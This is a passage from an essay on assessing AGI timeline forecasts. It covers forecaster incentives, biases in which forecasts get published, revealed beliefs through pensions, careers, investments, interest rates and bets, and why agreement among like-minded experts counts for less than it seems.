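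Another remedy, tested by Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) in *Creating Convergence*, worked much better. They asked half of their participants to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting the judge's award. The average gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's predictions was $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. There were only 49 pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a forecaster at an AI company could easily list the best reasons to think AGI is decades away, and a sceptic could list the best reasons to think it is close. Readers can check whether a published forecast includes such a list.

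### Does choosing a job change what people believe?

Choosing a job might itself change a person's beliefs. Someone who has left a secure university post for an AI company would probably like to think that AGI is close enough to justify the move.

The psychologist Jack Brehm studied a small version of this in 1956. Participants rated a set of household goods, chose one of two that they had rated about equally, then rated everything again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one. Psychologists usually attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. Every good feature of the rejected item conflicts with the choice, so people come to like it less. Researchers repeated the experiment in many forms over the next fifty years and got the same result.

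Chen and Risen argue in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that this result could appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are imprecise, so a person may prefer one of two items they rated the same. Their choice is further evidence of which one they liked more all along, and that existing preference will tend to give the chosen item a higher rating than the other when the person rates them again. The result could therefore be a selection effect, because participants' existing preferences, rather than chance, determined which items went into the "chosen" group.

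Asking people for their timelines before and after they take a job is not enough to prove that the job changed their forecasts, because a single answer can differ from what a person usually thinks. Suppose two students both answer "20 years" on a questionnaire about AGI, but one usually thinks it is about 15 years away and the other about 25. The first joins an AI company and the second goes into banking. A year later they answer the same questionnaire and give their usual answers. A researcher would see two people who agreed before they chose their careers and were ten years apart afterwards, and might conclude that working at an AI company had made one of them expect AGI sooner, even though neither had changed their mind.

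Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated Brehm's experiment with imaginary participants whose true preferences never changed. The chosen items still rose and the rejected ones still fell. The change was also larger after a difficult choice than after an easy one, as dissonance theory predicts. Chen and Risen also tested their argument on real people, who rated or ranked the items twice before choosing. The items they later chose had already risen relative to the ones they later rejected, so the choice could not have caused that change.

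Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that Chen and Risen's theorem is wrong as stated, though it holds in a particular case. The selection effect therefore doesn't have to appear in every such experiment. But the simulation shows that it can appear under ordinary assumptions, so experimenters still have to rule it out.

Many later experiments did so, and most of the evidence suggests that choosing does change preferences. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies whose designs avoid the problem. Across 2,191 participants, they found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign that publication bias explained it. But *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered experiment on decisions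 under risk that found no support for an effect of merely choosing. The effect may depend on what people are choosing between.

These experiments measured how much people liked things, whereas an AI timeline is a belief about the world. Choosing a career is a much bigger commitment than choosing a toaster, which could make the effect stronger. But people also learn far more from a year in a job than from choosing a toaster, and what they learn could outweigh the effect. It seems likely that some people adjust their timelines to fit the careers they have chosen, but I would be wary of any numerical estimate of this effect.

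### When the best forecast to publish is not the most likely one

A forecaster can also hold an accurate belief and publish something else. Economists have studied this mainly in professional forecasters of growth and inflation, because their forecasts are public and can be checked within a year or so.

Suppose ten forecasters are competing for a prize, which could be money or publicity, and those who turn out to be right share it equally. They all agree that there is a 30% chance that some AI milestone will come early and a 70% chance that it will come late. Two of them have publicly predicted "early" and eight have predicted "late". The expected share of the prize for each forecaster is the probability of being right divided by the number of people who made the same prediction:

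- early: 0.30 / 2 = 0.15
- late: 0.70 / 8 = 0.0875

Predicting "early" has almost twice the expected reward, although everyone thinks it is less likely to be right. One of the eight people predicting "late" could gain by switching, since a third person predicting "early" would expect 0.30 / 3, or 0.10. After that switch, seven people predict "late" and three publicly predict "early", even though they think it probably won't happen. Everyone then expects 0.10, so nobody would gain by switching.

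The incentive is to differ from other forecasters, which can mean predicting a late date. If eight forecasters had predicted "early" and two "late", the two would each expect 0.35 and the eight less than 0.04 each. In a field where nearly everyone expects AGI soon, a forecaster who wants attention may do better as a sceptic.

In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum modelled forecasters whose employers pay them partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity that comes from being right when others are wrong. In the model, forecasters with identical information publish different forecasts, and those who depend most on publicity move furthest from the consensus. The economists compared the model's predictions with twenty years of published forecasts of US economic growth. The consensus was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster,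 yet many regularly departed from it, and the size of the departures varied between industries roughly as the model predicted.

In this model, the group can be more informative than any one member. In the example, three out of ten forecasters predict "early", which matches the 30% probability they all accept. So you could learn the right probability by counting the forecasts, but not by asking one forecaster for a best guess.

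Concern for reputation can instead push forecasters toward the consensus, as Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen explain in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006). Suppose the consensus is that AGI is 20 years away, and one forecaster has private evidence that points to ten. If both deserve equal weight, the honest forecast is 15. An audience that expects honesty can infer from that forecast that the private evidence pointed to ten. But the forecaster expects the truth to be around 15, so evidence that pointed to ten will probably look inaccurate in hindsight. By saying 17.5, halfway between 15 and the consensus, the forecaster can make the audience think the evidence pointed to 15 and so appear better informed.

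Shading a forecast toward the consensus only works while the audience takes forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that once people expect the shading, forecasts become less precise but no longer lean systematically toward the consensus. They also find that in winner-take-all contests, forecasters are instead pushed to exaggerate their differences from one another.

The stage of a forecaster's career may affect whether the pressure to conform or the pressure to stand out is stronger. In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002), Owen Lamont found that as economic forecasters became older and more established, their predictions became more radical and less accurate. Being wrong along with everyone else is fairly safe for a junior forecaster, while an established one can survive being wrong alone. If AI forecasting is similar, famous people whom journalists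 like to quote may give more extreme dates, in either direction, than their less famous colleagues, though nobody has shown this.

These models fit short-term AI forecasts better than long-term ones, because they assume that forecasters expect the audience to see the result and judge them by it. That is reasonable for predictions about the coming year, which someone will check. But a person who predicts AGI in 2045 gets any publicity now and may have retired before anyone can check. For distant dates, the immediate reaction probably matters more to the forecaster than the chance of being right.

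### Which forecasts reach the public

AI Impacts gives several reasons why early forecasts are more likely to reach the public, even if everyone says exactly what they believe. People who expect human-level AI in ten years are more worried or excited about it than people who expect it in a hundred, so they talk about it more, and publishers are more interested in what they write. People also like to say things that others don't already believe, which could lead them to share very late forecasts as well as very early ones.

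Some of the bias comes from how people collect forecasts. The futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's dataset included Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's. It also originally included several predictions of "70 years" from a group who apparently had to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never", but left out the people who chose the other two answers. AI Impacts has tried to correct such errors.

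Someone who collects published forecasts without making any mistakes can still end up with a biased sample. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each expect human-level AI in a different decade of this century, and who each write a book about the year 2050. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, because it is part of the world they are describing. The others have no reason to bring it up. If we place each forecast in the middle of its decade, the median of all ten is 2050, but the median of the five that appear in the books is 2025.

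This bias should be weaker in surveys. Answering one takes much less effort than writing a book, and people usually agree to take part before they know all the questions. They don't need to have anything surprising to say, and their answers are usually anonymous, so expressing a particular view does little for their reputation. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys to estimate the size of the bias. The median date was less than a decade earlier in the statements than in the surveys, which AI Impacts calls a very rough estimate.

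This estimate only measures how much more biased public statements are than surveys, so it would miss any bias they share. It also dates from a time when forecasts typically gave dates several decades away. Taking eight years off a 40-year forecast is a modest change, but a five-year forecast can't be shortened by eight. I would use the estimate as evidence that public statements tend to give earlier dates than surveys, not as a fixed number of years to add to a date someone gives today.

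### Pressures toward early and late dates

AI forecasters face pressures toward both shorter and longer timelines. The evidence for these pressures is uneven, and much of it comes from other fields.

| Pressure | Direction | Evidence from AI | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising money | Earlier | Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract funding | People come to believe the side they argue for |
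| Recruiting staff | Earlier | Altman says the promise of AGI helped OpenAI recruit | As for raising money |
| Getting people to act urgently | Earlier | Public statements give earlier dates than surveys | As for raising money |
| Fear of ridicule | Later, where most people expect AGI late | Altman and Legg recall how people reacted to talk of AGI | Models in which forecasters protect their reputations |
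| Having been a public sceptic | Later | None that is direct | Choosing something makes people like it more |
| Having skills that AI threatens | Later | None that is direct | People in lawsuits judge evidence in their own favour |

Most of the evidence from AI is about whether a pressure exists, not how much it changes anyone's forecast. Altman's story shows that talk of AGI could attract some recruits, but he may have believed all of it. The gap between public statements and surveys is consistent with people exaggerating to create urgency, but it would also appear if worried people spoke up more often.

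The evidence about ridicule is a little better, because Altman and Legg saw the reactions themselves, though both also benefit from being seen as having been right when others laughed at them. A researcher in the 2010s who privately expected AGI by 2030 had good reason to keep quiet or name a later date.

The direction of this pressure depends on the audience. At a company where most people expect AGI within three years, an employee who predicts 25 years may look foolish. Past statements can also push a forecast in either direction. A campaigner who has warned for ten years that AGI is close would find it as embarrassing to say 2060 as a well-known sceptic would to say 2030.

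We can only infer how a threat to someone's skills affects their forecast. A translator or programmer whose income depends on AI staying worse than humans has a motive to believe that it will, just as a plaintiff has a motive to expect a large award. But losing your livelihood is also frightening, and fear could make someone expect the loss sooner. Without a study of people in these jobs, we can't say which effect is larger.

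Financial interests can also favor different forecasts for different audiences. A chief executive who is raising funds has a reason to say that AGI is close, but may have a reason to tell a regulator considering strict limits on powerful AI that such systems are a long way off. If the date changes with the audience, the executive probably doesn't believe at least one of the statements. Giving everyone the same date is some evidence of sincerity, but the debaters were apparently also sincere about beliefs they had picked up in 15 minutes.

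## What savings, careers and bets reveal about a forecaster's beliefs

Readers who don't trust a forecaster's words can look at the forecaster's actions. They can check, for example, whether a researcher who expects AGI within five years still pays into a pension. Economists call this approach revealed preference, which means inferring what people want or believe from what they do.

To infer people's beliefs from their actions, you need to know their aims, options and constraints. Suppose a traveller pays $50 for insurance that pays out $1,000 if the trip is cancelled. If the traveller cares only about the average outcome, they must think the chance of cancelling is more than 5%. But someone who couldn't afford to lose $1,000 might buy the policy even if they thought the chance was 2%, and someone whose credit card already covers cancellations might turn it down even if they thought it was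 20%. If the traveller needs insurance to get a visa, you can't infer from the purchase how likely they think cancelling is.

People who expect AGI soon can still make different choices about saving. In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one programmer whose timeline had shortened to 5–10 years had given up extreme saving and was spending more. A young doctor in India, who thought dying before 50 was more likely than not, was careful with money, reasoning that AGI would either fix everything or kill everyone, so savings would matter only if it came slowly and took people's jobs first. Another participant kept saving for early retirement because they would be too anxious without a nest egg. An observer who saw only their bank accounts would probably have guessed that the programmer expected AGI soon and the other two didn't.

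The doctor's reasoning resembles what card players call playing to your outs. A player who is probably losing plays as if the cards that could still win the game will come, because how they play makes no difference otherwise. Similarly, someone who is 95% sure that the world will end can sensibly plan for the other 5%.

### Pensions

Journalists often mention retirement savings when they write about people who fear AI, but the same decision not to save can reflect different expectations. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, was not putting money into his 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account. According to Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*, he saw a substantial long-run chance of catastrophe and wanted money he could get at. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,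 wasn't putting money into his 401(k) either. He said in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) that he doesn't expect the world to be around.

The economist Anton Korinek and his wife Sharon told Marketplace that they weren't saving for their children's college education, because they expected AI to be smarter than most people by then. They spent some of the money on an expensive holiday.

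A second-hand story suggests that whole workplaces may think this way. A member of the effective altruism forum recalls meeting an AI safety researcher at a London party in 2022 who said nobody at his organisation paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. But several people who replied to the post said they were still paying into theirs. News reports probably make skipping a pension look more common than it is, because a worried researcher with an ordinary pension is less newsworthy.

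A simple calculation shows what these choices could reveal. Suppose someone can spend a dollar now or put it into a pension, where an employer or the government adds u dollars. Let q be the chance that the money will be useless by retirement, either because its owner is dead or because everyone has all they need. Ignoring investment returns and any preference for having money sooner, saving pays if

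(1 − q)(1 + u) > 1, or q < u / (1 + u)

If the employer matches the contribution, u is 1, and saving is worthwhile as long as q is below 50%. If the only benefit is a tax advantage that adds 25%, u is 0.25, and saving is worthwhile only if q is below 20%. Someone who saw a 40% chance that the money would be useless should therefore save only as much as the employer matches. A colleague who saw only the matched contribution would think this person was saving normally, and one who saw only the refusal to save more would think they expected the world to end.

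To get from a timeline to q, you also need to know what the person thinks AGI would do to the value of money. In this table, money is useless only if AGI arrives before retirement and then makes it so:

| Chance of AGI before retirement | Chance that money is then useless | q | Save with a match? | Save with only the tax advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 9.5% | Yes | Yes |
| 95% | 40% | 38% | Yes | No |
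| 60% | 40% | 24% | Yes | No |
| 95% | 80% | 76% | No | No |

Three of these people are equally sure that AGI will arrive before they retire, yet each makes different choices. The person who puts the chance at only 60% behaves exactly like one of them. So saving for retirement doesn't show that someone is lying about a short timeline, and not saving may reflect pessimism about what happens after AGI more than a belief that it will come soon.

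The calculation could also explain the pension contributions at the organisation in London. If the employer matched only the minimum contribution, paying exactly the minimum would make sense for anyone whose q was between 20% and 50%. But British employers enrol most staff automatically, so the minimum is also roughly what people contribute if they never think about pensions.

Jeff Kaufman's *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) argues that people who expect enormous changes are often mistaken to avoid retirement accounts, at least in the US. He thinks the chance of wanting money in old age is large enough to plan for, even for people who are unusually optimistic or pessimistic about AI. Savers can also withdraw the money early in several ways, which partly answers Hendrycks's worry about access, and the law protects it better than ordinary savings. Early access lowers q in the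 calculation because the money is useful in more possible futures.

People may also leave their finances alone out of habit, or because they don't want to look strange. The psychologist Paul Bloom met a computer science professor who had just told an audience there was a 99% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within about ten years. Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and the professor avoided the question. Bloom suspected that the professor's views had no effect on how he lived. That may be right, but one forum writer points out that even people who know they are dying tend to change their non-medical spending surprisingly little. If a terminal diagnosis often doesn't change someone's finances, a forecast about AI may not either.

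### Careers and company shares

Changing jobs is usually a bigger sacrifice than skipping a pension contribution, so it can be better evidence of sincerity. Economists call an action a costly signal if it requires a sacrifice that someone without the belief wouldn't make. Giving up a large sum of money because of what AGI might do is much stronger evidence of sincerity than saying that AGI is close, which requires no sacrifice from an AI company's employee and may even help their career.

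Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, worked on governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares back.

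He expected to lose the money when he made the decision, so getting it back later doesn't weaken the evidence. The sacrifice may even have looked larger to him than to an outsider, since someone who thinks OpenAI could soon build AGI has reason to expect its shares to rise. His choice is strong evidence that he was worried about the company and wanted to be free to say so, but much weaker evidence about when he expected AGI. Someone who distrusted OpenAI just as much but expected AGI in 2035 could have made the same choice, and someone who trusted the company would have kept the shares even if they expected AGI in 2027.

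A career change that requires less sacrifice can fit an even wider range of AGI dates. Joshua Clymer took a gap year from his computer science and maths degree at Columbia University to work at the Center for AI Safety, and told Marketplace that he didn't think he would go back. He thought it very likely that AI would replace most jobs within two decades, which leaves plenty of time to finish a degree, even if his choice suggests that he expected AGI almost immediately. He left early because he wanted to work on safety while he could still help prevent a catastrophe. He also gave up less than he would have by dropping out, because students can usually return from a gap year.

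Neel Nanda's decision to stay at Google DeepMind and Jeffrey Ladish's decision to leave Anthropic also reveal more about how each thinks the risks of AI can be reduced than about when each expects AGI.

Employees' shares can be evidence of their beliefs if they chose to hold them. Suppose an AI company offers a new employee an extra $200,000 in salary or shares currently worth the same. Choosing the shares suggests that the employee expects them to rise, though tax and a taste for risk could also explain it. But an employee who expects AGI in three years and a catastrophe soon afterwards might prefer the cash. And if the company doesn't let staff sell, we can't infer what they believe now from the shares they still own.

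### Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund

Few people have staked as much on a short timeline as Leopold Aschenbrenner. He worked on OpenAI's safety team until the company fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, an account he disputes. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting very rapid AI progress, and then started a hedge fund of the same name. He expected more powerful AI to require enormous spending on chips, memory, data centres and electricity, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. The fund bought shares in companies that would benefit from this spending and bet against software companies such as Adobe.

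For two years this worked very well. According to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*, he raised $100 million and turned it into $40 billion. Other reports put the fund's size before summer 2026 at from more than $20 billion to $45 billion. In July 2026 he reported a 439% return for the first half of the year. Within days, falling AI shares led banks to demand repayment of his loans, and the fund had to sell most of its publicly traded shares to Citadel, a larger investment firm.

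The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). An investor who put in $100 on 1 January would have had $539 at the end of June and about $189 at the end of September. Someone who put in $100 on 1 July would have had $35 by the end of September. Aschenbrenner's view of AI apparently stayed the same while the investment results changed completely within a few weeks. AI shares fell further in October, after the period these figures cover.

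An investor who borrows can be right about AI and still lose most of their money. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own, borrows $200 and buys $300 of shares. If the shares fall by 25%, to $225, and the fund has to sell them to repay the loan, it has $25 left. If the shares then double, the fund still has $25, while an investor who put in $100 without borrowing has $150. These are not the real fund's numbers, but some of its shares did recover soon after it sold them. Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, argues that fortunes come from the size, timing and borrowing behind a trade rather than from being right.

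In November 2026, Aschenbrenner sent his investors a letter of more than 160 pages that forecast "full-on superintelligence" (AI far beyond human ability) in 2028. The letter followed a loss that might have led someone less convinced to give a vaguer date. Dina's *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (2026) reports that his fund has stopped borrowing and betting against shares for now. But Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) describes talks about borrowing again and possibly raising more money in 2027. About half of the fund's remaining $10 billion or so was in Anthropic before Anthropic went public.

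All this suggests that Aschenbrenner means what he says about AI. But hedge fund managers usually keep a share of the profits without repaying investors' losses, so they have more reason to take big risks than people investing their own savings. The fund's holdings also don't fully reflect his beliefs. His letter lists companies and assets that he expects to lose their value, but the fund isn't currently betting against them, because after July it can't take that kind of risk.

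It is also unclear how closely the bet tracks his timeline. Companies could spend heavily on data centres without anyone building superintelligence, and AI could advance quickly while AI shares fell. Anthropic's shares fell in November 2026 when one of its researchers announced that he had used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

Investing can also give a forecaster a new reason to exaggerate, because an investor whose forecasts move markets can profit from them even if they are wrong. After the letter began circulating, shares in one small computing company favoured in the letter rose by more than 50%, and recent filings show that the fund owned some. A stock analyst posted the letter online, so there is no sign that Aschenbrenner was trying to push up the price. His holdings make his forecast look sincere, but they are also a reason to check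 it carefully. He also has personal ties to the industry through his wife, who is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive.

### What interest rates suggest about investors' timelines

Interest rates depend on what millions of people do with their money, whereas one person's savings or investments may be unusual. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors widely expected AGI soon.

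The argument works whether people expect AGI to go well or badly. If they expect it to make them much richer, they have less reason to save now, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. If they expect it to kill them, they have no reason to save for the years afterwards. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so the interest rate rises. A standard formula, leaving out uncertainty, is

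r ≈ ρ + γg + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is how fast they expect their consumption to grow, δ is the annual chance of extinction, and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the interest rate by about a point. So does an extra percentage point in the annual chance of extinction.

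Rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when the three economists wrote, so they concluded that either AI capable of transforming the economy was unlikely within that period or the market was badly wrong. In the academic version of the argument, Chow and colleagues call real interest rates a promising way to forecast AI timelines, and find that rates tend to be higher in countries where people expect more growth.

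Low rates are better evidence against widespread confidence in AGI than against a moderate chance of it. Suppose savers expect growth of 2% a year without AGI. With AGI, they expect 2% for ten years and then 10% for the next twenty. If γ is 1 and everyone is certain that AGI is coming, the 30-year interest rate is 5.3 percentage points higher than it would be without AGI. A 50% chance adds only 1.7 points, and a 20% chance only 0.6. A bond pays the same in either future, but people value the payment more in the one without AGI because they are poorer, so that future counts for more in the bond's price. A rise of 0.6 points would be easy to miss among the other things that affect interest rates.

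Researchers can also look at how interest rates change when investors learn something about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major AI models. Interest rates on long-term bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. These falls were larger than would usually occur around randomly chosen dates. They were concentrated around the 17 dates when the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier, and there was no clear change around the 13 when it moved later.

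So investors seem to have responded to news about AI, but in the opposite direction from what the simple argument predicts. In Andrews and Farboodi's basic model, the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the perceived annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Either would be an odd response to good news about AI progress. They also consider that the gains from AI might go to rich people who save a lot of what they earn, or that AI might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

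The result also depends on which models are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added more open models, which anyone can download, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases but rose by about the same amount around open ones, and the overall effect was close to zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases after which the Metaculus date moved earlier and those after which it moved later. There are too few releases to derive a date for AGI from either result.

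Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the theory because economic growth can take different forms. For example, if AI led to treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might save more now to pay for them. A forum critic doubts that people who expect extinction borrow to spend, since doing so would be a bad strategy if they survived. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) argues that rates could also rise because households compete to be wealthy when transformative AI arrives, so high rates could reflect this competition as well as expected growth.

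In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth were still not showing up in interest rates. One possible reason is that most of the money in bond markets belongs to people and institutions outside Silicon Valley. A few thousand AI researchers could be certain that AGI was three years away without much effect on government bond prices. Interest rates don't depend on who answers a survey, but they give more weight to people with more money, who don't necessarily know more about AI.

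### Betting on the end of the world

A bet should be easier to interpret, because both sides agree on an event, a date and a price. But an ordinary bet on human extinction makes no sense for someone who expects it, because nobody will be left to pay them if they are right. A bet on unlimited abundance has a milder form of this problem, because the winner may have no use for the money.

A bet on human extinction can work if the sceptic pays first. In about 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky can use the money until 2030, as he could with a loan, but he owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, only if humanity still exists then.

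The terms determine what the bet reveals, as they do with pensions. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should expect to gain if he thinks the chance of extinction by 2030 is above 50%. But repaying double after 13 years is an interest rate of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and an ordinary loan would also go unpaid if humanity died out. If he could have borrowed $100 at 2% above inflation, he would owe about $129 instead of $200 if the world survived, so the loan would have been a better deal however likely he thought extinction was. The 50% figure applies only if he had no cheaper way to get the money and didn't mind when he spent it.

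Caplan's side of the bet also reveals little about his beliefs. Investing the $100 elsewhere at 5% a year above inflation would have given him about $189 in 2030 if the world survived, compared with $200 from the bet. Extinction would make both worthless, so the bet is slightly better for him whatever he thinks the chance of extinction is, as long as Yudkowsky repays him. The bet alone therefore can't show how far apart their beliefs are. With only $100 at stake, both may also have cared less about the money than about showing publicly that they were willing to bet.

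A larger loan would be more informative but harder to arrange. The sceptic has to trust the believer to repay a large sum years later, and a believer who expects the world to end has little reason to keep the money available. The sceptic could ask for a house as security, but a person with a house can usually borrow from a bank instead. The believer may also lose by being slightly wrong about the date. Someone who borrows until 2030, expecting a catastrophe before then, will have to repay in full if it comes in 2032.

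These problems mostly disappear if people bet on a question that will be settled sooner, such as whether an AI system will pass a particular test by the end of next year, because the winner can then collect the money and spend it. But such a bet reveals only what they think about the test, and two people can agree about next year's test scores while disagreeing by decades about when AGI will arrive.

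Refusing to bet is weak evidence of insincerity. A forecaster may dislike gambling, have no spare money, or suspect that anyone offering a bet knows something they don't. Advisers and officials may also avoid betting or investing because it would create a conflict of interest. This gives them less financial reason to skew their forecasts, but it also leaves readers with less evidence that the forecasts are sincere.

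### Sincerity and accuracy

The best evidence of a forecaster's sincerity is a large, avoidable sacrifice that makes little sense without the belief. Kokotajlo's decision about his shares comes closest. Skipping a pension is weaker evidence, especially for a young person who can make up the contributions later. Publicity weakens it further, because a campaigner who tells a reporter about an empty retirement account may gain credibility worth more than the contributions.

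Strength of belief is harder to measure. Even a simple financial choice gives only a limit on someone's probability, such as "above 50%" for a person who turns down a matched contribution, and that limit depends on what else the person could have done with the money. Kokotajlo gave up far more than a few pension payments, but we can't sensibly convert his sacrifice into a probability that AGI will arrive by a certain year.

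A strong, sincere belief can also be wrong. Aschenbrenner was presumably as sincere in June 2026, when his fund had grown more than fivefold in six months, as he was in July, when it nearly collapsed. He wrote afterwards that many of his predictions had come true, but Sen's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3* quotes him as saying that "we also learned how wrong we could be". Whether believers' sacrifices are evidence about AI itself is a separate question, but they can't be conclusive, since Caplan and Yudkowsky both bet money on their beliefs and only one of them can win.

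## When believers' actions are taken as evidence for the forecast

A researcher who gives up money or a career because they expect AGI soon is probably sincere. People often also treat the sacrifice as evidence that AGI is close. They ask why so many clever people would join AI companies, or why investors would pay for so many data centres, if nothing big was about to happen.

Suppose an argument convinces a researcher that AGI will arrive within five years. She says so in an interview, leaves her university for an AI company, buys shares in a chipmaker and signs a public warning. All four actions stem from the same argument, so they give only one reason to expect AGI soon, though someone who reads about them may count four.

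Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Under the rule, a reader turns a probability into odds, then multiplies the odds by how much more likely the evidence is if the forecast is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% probability of AGI within five years, which is odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, and thinks an informed person has a 60% chance of expecting AGI within five years if it is coming and a 40% chance if it isn't. Learning that the researcher expects it then multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and raises the probability to 39%. A reader who counts the interview, the job, the shares and the warning separately multiplies by 1.5 four times and reaches 68%.

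Her actions do add evidence if the reader wasn't sure she meant what she said. Suppose the reader thought there was a 50% chance that she would predict AGI soon whatever she believed. Her interview would then raise the reader's probability of AGI soon only to 33%, and a sacrifice that proved her sincere would raise it to 39%. Further sacrifices wouldn't change it unless they showed that her belief was stronger than she had admitted.

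A company's forecast can also seem to come from several sources. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* discusses Anthropic's prediction that AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic made the prediction in its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, citing an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Its co-founder Jack Clark confirmed that September that the company still held roughly this view. A reader shouldn't count these statements as separate forecasts. Redwood Research adds that most of Anthropic's employees may not share the view, so a reader shouldn't count each employee as further support either.

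### What makes opinions independent

Two people's opinions are independent, as the term is used here, if one person's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely. Independent forecasters can agree or know each other. But if two forecasters learned from the same report, or one copied the other, a mistake in the original will probably appear in both forecasts.

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) worries that effective altruists were treating each other's timelines as independent when most of them came from the same ten or so people. One person who replied had heard more than a dozen people in 2018 say that AI was about to reach a certain milestone. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had told them. Some of those people had heard it from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. About a year later, Hassabis turned out to be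 right, but the dozen people had added no evidence to his opinion.

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023), a follow-up survey, asked 91 forum users whose views they relied on most. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for a detailed model of AI timelines, followed by Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Anyone could take the survey, so the respondents may not represent the forum, and some may have named themselves because it sounds better.

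Hearing the reasons for a forecast doesn't necessarily make someone's opinion independent. Another person who replied to Clarke pointed out that people may think a technical argument has persuaded them when they are just trusting the person who made it. They may also never hear the counterarguments, because the people they talk to don't know or don't mention them.

### Forty people who agree

Suppose an organisation hires 40 people who all expect AGI within five years, and all 40 tell a journalist so. If their opinions were independent and the journalist had picked them at random from everyone who is well informed, their agreement would be overwhelming evidence for the forecast. If each opinion multiplied the odds by 1.5, all 40 together would multiply them by about 11 million, raising a 30% probability to over 99.9999%.

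But the organisation hired them because they had short timelines. It would have 40 believers whether AGI was five years away or fifty, so their agreement is about equally likely either way. This multiplies the odds by roughly 1, and the probability stays near 30%.

Other fields also attract believers. According to figures quoted in the discussion of Clarke's first post, 70% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned toward the existence of God, compared with 16% of all philosophers surveyed. Philosophers of religion know the arguments better, but many of them probably chose the subject because they already believed.

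Disagreement within the organisation would be more informative. If 15 of the 40 said they had joined expecting AGI soon but no longer did, a reader would want to know what had changed their minds. It would also help to know how hard it was to find 40 believers, since that depends on how common the belief is outside the organisation.

Suppose a pollster picks 40 informed people at random, and 24 of them expect AGI within five years. As before, the expected share is 60% if the forecast is true and 40% if it is false. Each of those 24 answers multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each of the other 16 divides them by 1.5. Together they multiply the odds by 1.5 to the power of 8, or about 25.6, which raises the probability from 30% to 92%. A modest majority of randomly chosen people can therefore be much stronger evidence than complete agreement among people hired for their views.

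### How many opinions a group is worth

The 92% figure depends on the 40 people making their judgments independently. Picking them at random prevents an employer's preferences from affecting the result, but they may still have read the same articles and made the same mistakes.

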